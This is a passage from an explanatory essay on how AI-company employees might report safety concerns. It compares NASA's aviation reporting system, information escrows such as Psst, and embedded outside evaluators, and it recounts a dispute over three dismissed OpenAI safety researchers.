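Pilots also benefit from reporting. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no fine or suspension, provided the pilot has no violation in the previous five years. The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time.

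| | ASRS | An AI company's own channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can learn the reporter's name | NASA, which has no power to punish them | The employer, if anonymity fails |
| What the reporter gains | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake | Protection from retaliation, if they can prove it |
| Number of reports | 106,087 in 2023 | Probably a handful a year |
| Use of a report without identifying details | A confusing chart is a danger to every pilot | A concern about one decision may be impossible to investigate |

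The last difference is the hardest to overcome. If the report about the September test left out the company, model and date, readers would know only that a developer had left a dangerous result out of a summary. Other developers might learn something from that, but nobody could correct the summary.

Removing the right details also takes expertise. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, who know which details could identify a crew. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* puts the cost of processing aviation reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. An outsider who handled ten reports a year for one AI company would need comparable expertise but couldn't spread the cost over as many reports.

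Airlines also run their own reporting channels. NASA expected to receive about 126,000 aviation reports in 2025, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their internal systems. These programmes generally rest on an agreement between the airline, its pilots' union and the FAA that gives pilots limited immunity. NASA warns that even with such an agreement, fear of legal liability can distort a company's investigations, and that companies may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information.

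AI companies could likewise forward reports to a shared outside body. But most AI researchers have no union to negotiate the terms, and there are so few large developers that readers might recognise the company even if a report didn't name it.

### Escrow, and a fact that only two people know

In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic described a way to help people who are afraid to speak first. A person gives a report to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions agreed in advance. For example, someone who has been sexually harassed might ask the intermediary to forward the complaint only if at least one other person makes a similar one. Callisto, an American nonprofit, applied the idea to sexual assault at universities by matching entries that name the same perpetrator.

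Psst, another nonprofit, offers an escrow to technology workers, particularly those with information about AI. Its co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, says that many of them want to share what they know anonymously and keep their jobs, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers at the time of the article.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab helped to build Psst's "digital safe". The lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* explains that the system first checks that a report comes from a genuine insider, then stores it in encrypted form. It unlocks the report only when enough others arrive about the same company and subject. The lab built new tools for the insider check because an ordinary login or email check can reveal who the person is. Gibson told TIME about a plan to have secure language models match reports,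 so that even she wouldn't see a report unless another one matched it.

An escrow works best when many people have seen the same problem. An escrow that requires two reports will release nothing if only one person comes forward, but it might make each person more willing to report.

| People who know the fact | Direct channel, 20% willing: at least one report | Escrow, 20% willing: two or more reports | Escrow, 40% willing: two or more reports |
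|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 66% |
| 12 | 93% | 73% | 98% |

If the escrow doubles people's willingness to report, it does better than the direct channel for a fact that twelve people know and about as well for one that five know. It does much worse for the September test, which only two people can report. To equal the direct channel's 36% there, the escrow would have to triple each person's willingness, to 60%. The two researchers may influence each other, which would make a match more likely. But if they already trust each other enough to discuss the problem, they have little need for an escrow to bring them together.

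Even a match has a drawback, because when the escrow releases two reports, the manager knows that both researchers reported the September test. If one of them had reported it directly, the manager would have had two suspects. The researchers can at least confirm each other's accounts, and two witnesses are harder to dismiss than one.

If one of the two helped to write the misleading summary, there may never be a match, and the other's report could stay locked while the company releases the model. An escrow could avoid this by letting people set a date after which a lawyer reads the report even without a match. It could also match reports by broader subjects, such as "missing test results", so that the researcher's report might match one from a different team about a different test. That would show a pattern, but each incident would still have only one witness.

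### Evaluators inside the company

Two AI companies have given outside evaluators more access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

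An employee who talks to an evaluator in person isn't anonymous, but the evaluator may be able to protect them in ways a web form can't. If METR's staff routinely compared test logs with the summaries that go to the board, they could find the missing September result themselves and report it as their own discovery. A tip from one of the two researchers would then only help them decide where to look first.

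This works only if the evaluators check many tests. If they ask for the September logs the day after having coffee with one of the two researchers, the manager can guess what happened. A company may also be able to see which files the evaluators open and whom they meet. Evaluators can make this less revealing by choosing some files at random and speaking to every member of a team.

The power to redact also puts sources at risk, because a company has to read a draft before it can decide what to remove. Evaluators who want to protect a source therefore have to take out identifying details before the company sees the text. Redactions can also be extensive. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

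The legal position of staff who talk to evaluators is also uncertain. SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. LawAI notes that the evaluators aren't protected from retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

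On October 9, 2026, about a month before it announced its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

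The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Staff who follow OpenAI's information policies can talk to evaluators without risking their jobs if OpenAI's account is right, but if Korbak's is, someone can lose their job over how they handle a conversation that their work requires. Most employees can't tell which account is true, and the cautious response is to say less to outsiders. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff at OpenAI have done so. The agreements with the four organisations may help by making such conversations a normal part of work, but only if staff know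 what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could tell them in writing which subjects they may discuss without asking a manager first, because asking would reveal who wanted to talk.
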